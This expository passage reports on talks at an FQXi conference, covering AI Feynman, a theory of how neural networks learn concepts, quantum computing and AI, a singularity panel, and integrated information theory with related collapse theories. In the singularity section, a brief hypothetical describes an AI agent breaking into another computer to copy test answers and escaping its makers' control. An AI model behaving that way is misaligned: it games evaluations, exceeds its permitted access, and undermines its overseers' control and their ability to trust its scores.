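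In FQXi's podcast episode *Building an AI Physicist*, released on 9 August 2019, Tegmark discussed how difficult it is to create trustworthy AI and how his program had rediscovered Feynman's equations. His slides ended with the hope that AI would one day find a useful new equation in physics.

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the program that looks for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, and reports that it typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise. Tegmark said at MIT that, given data on the energy of fast-moving objects, the program found both Einstein's exact formula and the approximation ½mv² taught in schools. Such approximations may be useful in fields that have no exact laws.

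Researchers have also used AI Feynman on historical astronomy. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) cites an earlier project that recovered the orbit of Mars from Kepler's Rudolphine tables after researchers built some physical knowledge into the search. According to the paper, automated symbolic regression still needs experts to prepare the data, and above all to choose the coordinates, and the programs struggle to tell a basic law from noise and small disturbances. Tegmark had admitted the problem with coordinates in 2020, and his work on video has not solved it for real observations.

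### Ganguli on how networks learn concepts

Surya Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, looked for laws that describe how neural networks learn, whereas Tegmark wanted to replace a trained network with a formula. Ganguli's talk had the same title as the paper *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which is about why children and neural networks both tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. For example, they separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish.

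Saxe and colleagues studied a network that takes the name of an item and predicts its properties. The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, and it has one hidden layer between input and output. The hidden layer doesn't let a linear network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for this learning exactly.

A slightly simplified version of their example has two animals, a canary and a salmon, and two plants, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move and both plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Knowing whether something is an animal or a plant helps to predict all six properties, while knowing whether an animal is a canary or a salmon helps to predict only flying and swimming.

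The theory gives each distinction a strength, *s*, based on how much of the pattern in the data it explains. In this example the animal–plant distinction is √3, or about 1.7, times as strong as the canary–salmon one. The time needed to learn a distinction is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small strength the distinction has in the network at the start. Because *s* divides the whole expression, the network takes up to 1.7 times as long to tell the canary from the salmon as to tell animals from plants. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/ε). Strength then has little effect, and the network learns every distinction at nearly the same time.

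The theory also explains why a network that has learned what animals are like, but can't yet separate birds from fish, starts to predict that salmon can fly. It corrects this mistake as it learns the difference. A network without a hidden layer never goes through this stage. Children make similar errors, such as believing that worms have bones, which nobody taught them and which they can't have observed.

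Some categories are too faint for the network to learn. Saxe and colleagues found a threshold that depends on how many items and features a category includes, and how clearly those features stand out from the background. The threshold is fairly low. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a network can pick out a category of 40 items that share 40 features, even with a lot of noise.

Real networks are not linear, so the theory can't account for everything they do. Saxe and colleagues showed that its predictions resemble the behaviour of a more complex, nonlinear network, but only qualitatively. The theory explains the order in which a network learns things, but not what each of 867,488 parameters does, and Tegmark could not use it to predict when his Atari player might fail.

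*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) cites the theory and examines word co-occurrence as the source of similar hierarchies. Ganguli now directs a collaboration on the physics of learning backed by the Simons Foundation, according to the blog post *physics learning computation* (2026). His former student Daniel Kunin is among the researchers who argue that deep learning will eventually have a scientific theory, a view that Imbue's *learning mechanics* calls a little controversial in the field.

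The premise of Tegmark's talk still applies, as companies have since deployed far more powerful systems than the ones he described without being able to fully explain how they work.

### Lloyd's question about quantum computers

In a talk that morning, Seth Lloyd had asked what quantum computation "can and can't help with" in bringing about general artificial intelligence. Experts still disagree. Spiropulu and Neven, who is head of Google's quantum AI laboratory, argue that AI will need quantum computers for some tasks, such as simulating molecules and other quantum systems to produce training data. They also cite factoring a 2,048-bit number, which they say would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. Their evidence that no fast classical method exists is that people have searched for one for about fifty years without success. Quantum Frontiers' *Can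 AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) sets out conditions under which no efficient classical program could learn a task even with training data. The physicist Chad Orzel counters in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025) that quantum computers speed up only a narrow class of problems and that current AI mostly involves other kinds of calculation. The two positions are compatible if the question is about *general* intelligence, because a quantum computer could be valuable to an AI that studies chemistry without being what makes the AI intelligent.

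### The panel on a singularity

The afternoon session ended with the panel "Will we hit an AI singularity?" An AI singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves AI so fast that it replaces human intelligence as the driver of history. FQXi listed Susan Schneider as moderator. The listed panelists were Ganguli, the materials scientist Andrew Briggs, the artificial-life researcher Olaf Witkowski, and Michael Vassar, a former president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

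FQXi paraphrased the discussion in live tweets. According to the tweets, Vassar described AGI as something nobody knew how to build or control. Briggs talked about governance and the difference between technical and moral decisions. Ganguli brought up attention, bias and work, and Witkowski raised AI's possible influence on people. Schneider asked about enhancing humans, the subject of her talk the next day, and Tegmark joined in from the audience.

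The panellists seem to have disagreed mainly about which problem deserved attention. Vassar worried about a future system that its makers might be unable to control. Ganguli and Witkowski were concerned about bias, the loss of work and influence over what people think, which would remain problems even if a singularity never came. Briggs's distinction applies to both groups of problems. Engineers can measure how often a program makes a mistake, but they can't settle by measurement alone which mistakes are acceptable or who should decide.

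Schneider's question raised another possibility, that people might use technology to enhance themselves instead of being left behind. That would change who takes part in a singularity, but it would solve Vassar's problem only if enhanced people also became better at controlling AI.

The panel also discussed whether a singularity would require AI to have a will. If it does, a system that only solves problems, like a chess program, could never bring one about, however capable it became. But AI could improve AI without wanting to, because companies and researchers have their own reasons for building better systems and could ask a program to design its successor.

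People could also lose control of an AI that has no will. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get the highest score it can on a test, and the agent breaks into another computer to copy the answers. It would have escaped its makers' control even though nobody had given it a desire for power.

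## Consciousness and whether physics can say what has it

A chess program can solve difficult problems without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. On Wednesday the conference turned to experience, such as the taste of a strawberry or the redness of red. Explaining why physical processes produce any experience at all is what Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. Aaronson described the main difficulty in the slides for his talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (Aaronson, 2019). For any description of the physical world, however complete, one can imagine a world that fits it exactly but in which nobody feels anything, and no observation would distinguish that world from ours.

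Aaronson set that problem aside for what he calls the "pretty-hard problem" of determining which physical systems are conscious, and ideally how conscious they are, without explaining why. He named it in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, and joked that a solution would reduce the debates over abortion, animal rights and AI to calculation. The pretty-hard problem is close to FQXi's own question about judging whether other minds are conscious.

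Answers to the pretty-hard problem are difficult to check because nobody has a consciousness meter. Aaronson thinks people can only judge them by logic, simplicity and agreement with clear cases. A good theory should imply that people are conscious, dogs less so, and rocks not at all.

### What Φ measures

Integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's answer to the pretty-hard problem, gives each system a number, Φ (phi), for how much its parts work as a whole. The theory has had several definitions of Φ. Aaronson used a simplified early one:

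1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Keep B in its current state, set A at random, and measure in bits how uncertain B's next state becomes. Then do the same with A and B exchanged, and add the two results.
3. Repeat this for every possible division. Choose the division with the smallest total relative to the size of its smaller part. Its total is Φ.

The simplest example is a "dyad", two on-off elements, A and B, that swap states at every step. If A's state is random, B's next state has one bit of uncertainty. The same is true of B's effect on A, so Φ is 2. If each element only copied its own state, neither would affect the other and Φ would be 0.

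The number of divisions roughly doubles with each added element, so nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain. Aaronson's objection doesn't depend on this practical problem.

### Aaronson's grid

Φ is large when a system cannot be split into two weakly connected halves. Computer scientists call a network with this property an expander, because any moderately sized group of its elements connects to a larger group of others. Expanders can be very simple, with only three wires from each element, and engineers use them in error-correcting codes.

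Max Tegmark, who had adopted IIT, had challenged Aaronson to support his doubts with a calculation. Aaronson chose a system that treats a list of *n* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at *n* points. DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors. Every output depends on every input, and in a slightly altered version Φ equals half of the information in the system. If *n* were about 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain.

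Aaronson had to alter the system because every division of the original tied for the minimum, which left Φ undefined. He made some of the outputs duplicates, which reduced the system's integration but gave it a large, definite Φ. He took this as a sign that the definition was fragile.

In Tuscany Aaronson also used a simpler example, a flat grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The Φ of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a trillion gates would give a Φ of around a million. A big enough grid would have a higher Φ than the brain, and Aaronson asked in his slides whether it would then be to humans as humans are to bacteria.

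He concluded that any theory is "doomed to failure" if it says enough complexity or interconnection produces consciousness. The grid alone doesn't prove a claim that broad, but the same method should work against any quantity that an engineer can increase without limit by wiring simple parts together. It doesn't work against theories that require the parts to do something specific. In a comment on the 2014 post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested one such requirement, that higher processes in a brain monitor and interrupt lower ones, which doesn't happen in a grid of XOR gates of any size.

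### Tononi's reply

Tononi accepted that the grid is conscious. In a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he argued that science often overturns common sense, as it overturned the belief that the Sun went round the Earth. He also tried to make the conclusion less strange. A person looking at a blank wall is aware of many locations, each to the left or right of others and nearer or farther away. Tononi argued that some physical mechanism must have the same structure as this experience, and that a grid does.

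Aaronson replied that a rope also has points to the left and right of each other, yet IIT gives a line of gates almost no Φ, however long it is. His main answer was that people use clear cases to fix what "consciousness" means before they have any theory of it, so a theory can be tested against those cases. Similarly, "hot" meant whatever boiling water has more of than ice, so people would throw away a new thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice.

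Tononi also relied on a clear case, the cerebellum. This region at the back of the brain has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but losing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi counted this as evidence for IIT because the cerebellum's wiring seems poor at integrating information. Aaronson objected that, by the same reasoning, the unconscious grid must be evidence against the theory.

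A reader of the blog pointed out that people without a cerebellum can report that they are still conscious, which is evidence that the cerebellum isn't part of *their* consciousness, whereas a grid can't report anything. The cerebellum can therefore still be used to test what IIT predicts about human brains, but the reader's point doesn't support extending the theory to grids.

Another reader, Adam McKenty, questioned the clear cases. Each person observes consciousness directly in only one system. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed, and said that the pretty-hard problem concerns the *observable* signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. That makes the problem easier to work on, but something without those signs might still be conscious.

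Aaronson ended his talk with conditions that might be necessary for consciousness, though not sufficient:

- intelligent behaviour, perhaps enough to pass some sort of Turing test;
- the ability to surprise outside observers;
- not being a giant table of stored answers, or a "Boltzmann brain" that chance fluctuations have briefly assembled;
- taking full part in the arrow of time, by constantly turning microscopic events into permanent records.

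The grid fails the first condition. A dog would fail it too if the test required conversation, but Aaronson considers dogs conscious, so the test would have to be much broader than Turing's.

### Integrated information theory since 2019

Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues published version 4.0 of the theory in 2023. It describes an experience by a "φ-structure", which includes the relations between the experience's parts. The number of relations rises quickly with the number of elements. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) describes one system of three elements with 60 relations and one of five with more than 13,000. It gives the dyad's Φ as 2 in version 2.0, 1 in version 3.0 and 4 in version 4.0. These figures support Aaronson's earlier complaint that Tononi claimed to derive Φ from basic truths about experience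 but kept changing its definition. The dyad is slightly conscious in every version, however, so the claim that very simple systems have experiences has not changed.

The largest test of IIT against a rival theory appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The rival was global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories helped the Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscience laboratories, design the test. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture, but the researchers didn't find this. The rival theory's supporters predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, which the researchers mostly didn't find either. They didn't measure Φ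 itself, so the result counts against IIT's account of the brain but doesn't settle whether grids are conscious.

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling IIT pseudoscience, and others in the field responded strongly, as *Scientific American* reported in *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*. Aaronson's criticism in 2014 was milder. He called the theory "demonstrably wrong" but put it in the top 2% of mathematical theories of consciousness, because most of the others were too vague even to be wrong. IIT's predictions about brains are science by any ordinary standard, since one of them has failed. The pseudoscience charge fits better with the claim about grids, which no experiment can check.

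### Chalmers and the Zeno problem

In Tuscany, Chalmers applied IIT to a different question, whether consciousness causes wave-function collapse, in a short version of "Zeno Goes to Copenhagen". Textbook quantum mechanics says that collapse happens when someone makes a measurement, but doesn't define measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that a measurement is a conscious observation. He thought it absurd that his friend in the sealed laboratory could be in a combination, or superposition, of two experiences.

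The idea that consciousness collapses the wave function has few supporters among physicists, partly because it seems to require dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Many philosophers reject dualism because physics seems to leave no role for a separate mind. *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) points out that these objections depend on each other, since consciousness would have a role in physics if it caused collapse. Chalmers and McQueen say that they are exploring the idea, not endorsing it, and that both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse.

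Their main objection is to the simplest version of the idea, in which consciousness can never be in a superposition. Under the Schrödinger equation, a system can get from one definite state to another only by passing through superpositions of the two, which at first are almost entirely the old state. A measurement at that early stage nearly always returns the system to the old state. Frequent measurement therefore slows change, and continuous measurement stops it. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible.

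Suppose, in the simplest two-state case, that a sleeping brain would pass smoothly from unconscious to conscious in one minute if nothing measured it. If it is measured ten times at even intervals, the chance of finding it unconscious every time is 78%. With 100 measurements, the chance is about 98%. A rule that consciousness can never be in a superposition has the same effect as measuring it continuously, so the brain would never wake up, and consciousness could never have begun in a universe that started without it.

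"Zeno Goes to Copenhagen" extends the problem to almost any theory in which measurement causes collapse, whether or not measurement involves a mind. If measuring can be in a superposition, the textbook rule doesn't determine what happens next. If it can't, no measurement can ever start or finish.

### The repaired theory and its tests

Chalmers and McQueen avoid the problem by allowing superpositions of consciousness but making them unstable. They borrow their mathematics from the physicist Philip Pearle, in whose theory superpositions of matter in different places collapse by themselves, very slowly for single particles and very fast for large objects. Pearle compares the process to two gamblers who bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one is ruined. A gambler who starts with $60 against the other's $40 wins 60% of the time. The possible outcomes of a quantum measurement compete in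 the same way, and the chance of each matches the usual quantum rule.

In the repaired theory, the superposed states are different experiences. Φ can't distinguish them, because seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one may involve the same amount of consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen instead use the "Q-shape", version 3.0's mathematical description of what an experience is like. The more two Q-shapes differ, the faster a superposition of them collapses. Superpositions of similar Q-shapes last long enough for the brain to change, while superpositions of very different ones collapse before anyone could notice seeing both colours.

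An experimenter could test this by putting a supposedly conscious system into a superposition and looking for interference, the pattern that appears only if the superposition survives. The dyad is the obvious candidate because it is so small. At Aaronson's suggestion, Chalmers and McQueen considered the Fredkin gate, a quantum circuit in which one bit controls whether two others swap. Experimenters had built one in 2016, and it worked without collapsing. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Chalmers and McQueen present this as refuting the simple Q-shape theory. They withdraw that conclusion in the 2021 paper because information in the gate flows only one way and its Φ is probably zero. A proper test needs a system with feedback, perhaps between trapped ions.

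Chalmers and McQueen expect such superpositions to survive in larger and larger quantum computers. They could then say that consciousness begins only above some level of Φ, that collapse is slow, or that IIT is the wrong theory. Experiments can therefore rule out particular versions of the idea that consciousness causes collapse, but the general idea will be very hard to refute.

McQueen later worked on the dyad with Ian Durham and Markus Müller, who were both on the Tuscan programme. They designed a circuit for putting it into a superposition, possibly with two photons going round a loop of optical cable. They also found a mathematical difficulty with the repair. Each "collapse operator" in the equations gives every experience a position on a line, and the speed of collapse depends on the distance between positions. Three experiences that all differ equally from one another can't fit on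 a line, because the outer two would be farther apart than either is from the middle one. They need a plane, and so a second operator. More complicated experiences need many more operators. By Chalmers and McQueen's formula, a dyad needs 96 and a system of ten elements needs more than two billion.

That makes the theory much less simple than it first appears. Another problem is that version 4.0 of IIT gives all four states of the dyad the same φ-structure. A superposition of those states would no longer be a superposition of different experiences, so the easiest test would not work.

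A recent experiment has constrained the theory from which the repair takes its mathematics. If matter collapses by itself, as Pearle proposed, the collapse should jostle charged particles and make them give off faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for this radiation in an underground detector holding 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. They tightened the limits on the standard form of Pearle's theory about a hundredfold, and those on a related theory, in which gravity causes collapse, fivefold. For the first time, they also excluded values in the range that physicists originally proposed for Pearle's theory. FQXi helped pay for the work, which *Physical Review Letters* published in March 2026.

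In Chalmers and McQueen's theory, collapse depends on differences between experiences, not on where matter is, so these limits don't apply to it directly. Unless xenon atoms are conscious, the theory gives no reason to expect X-rays from them. The limits could matter for one variant that Chalmers and McQueen mention, in which even the smallest particles have some consciousness and their superpositions slowly collapse.

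### Bach and Müller on mind and matter

Joscha Bach argued that consciousness fits within an entirely physical world. According to FQXi's summary of his talk, he defended computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computation, and described a model of consciousness based on attention. He had published such a model shortly before, in "The Cortical Conductor Theory". In it, one part of the brain directs attention among the others and keeps a record of what it attended to, and conscious experience is the memory of that record. If Bach is right, a computer that ran the same process would be conscious too, whereas according to IIT, an ordinary computer could simulate a whole brain and have almost no consciousness, because consciousness depends on the computer's physical wiring.

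Müller started from the observer instead of the physical world. In an essay for FQXi's 2018 contest, *Mind before matter* (Müller, 2018), he describes everything an observer perceives and remembers at one moment as a string of bits. A single law gives the probability of the next string. Sequences that a short computer program could produce are more probable, and each bit added to the shortest program roughly halves the probability. Müller proves that a pattern which has held in all of an observer's past states will probably continue, so the observer comes to experience something like a stable world with simple laws. An observer with a long, orderly past should therefore not expect to turn out to be a Boltzmann brain. Müller acknowledges FQXi's funding for the project in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (Müller, 2017).

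Despite its title, the essay says that it uses "mind" as a technical term that doesn't mean consciousness. Müller assumes a first-person perspective for every string of bits, so his theory can't determine which physical systems have one. Bach's model at least gives a criterion, though a critic could still ask why remembering what one attended to should feel like anything.

### Musser on what physics might gain

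In the 2017 *Nautilus* article that quotes Chalmers's remark from Banff, the science writer George Musser argued for bringing physics and consciousness research together. He described another way to test whether integrated information causes collapse. An experimenter could compare a speck of dust with a bacterium of the same size and mass, to see whether the bacterium, which has more integrated information, is harder to keep in a superposition. Angelo Bassi, a physicist who works on collapse theories, told Musser that integrated information was too abstract for this purpose. He wanted a definition of consciousness in terms of the arrangement of particles in the brain.

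Musser also thought that IIT could be useful to physicists even if it was wrong about consciousness. His example was work by Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, on why large-scale descriptions of nature succeed so well. A system might have four states, one of which always leads back to itself while the other three lead at random to one another. Knowing the current state gives about 0.8 bits of information about the next. If a scientist treats the three random states as one, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves, and knowing the current state gives a full bit. The coarser description predicts better because it leaves out noise. Hoel concludes that a mind can be a real cause of behaviour, rather than just shorthand for what its atoms do. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies causation, found the work interesting but worried that Hoel's measure doesn't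 separate causation from correlation.
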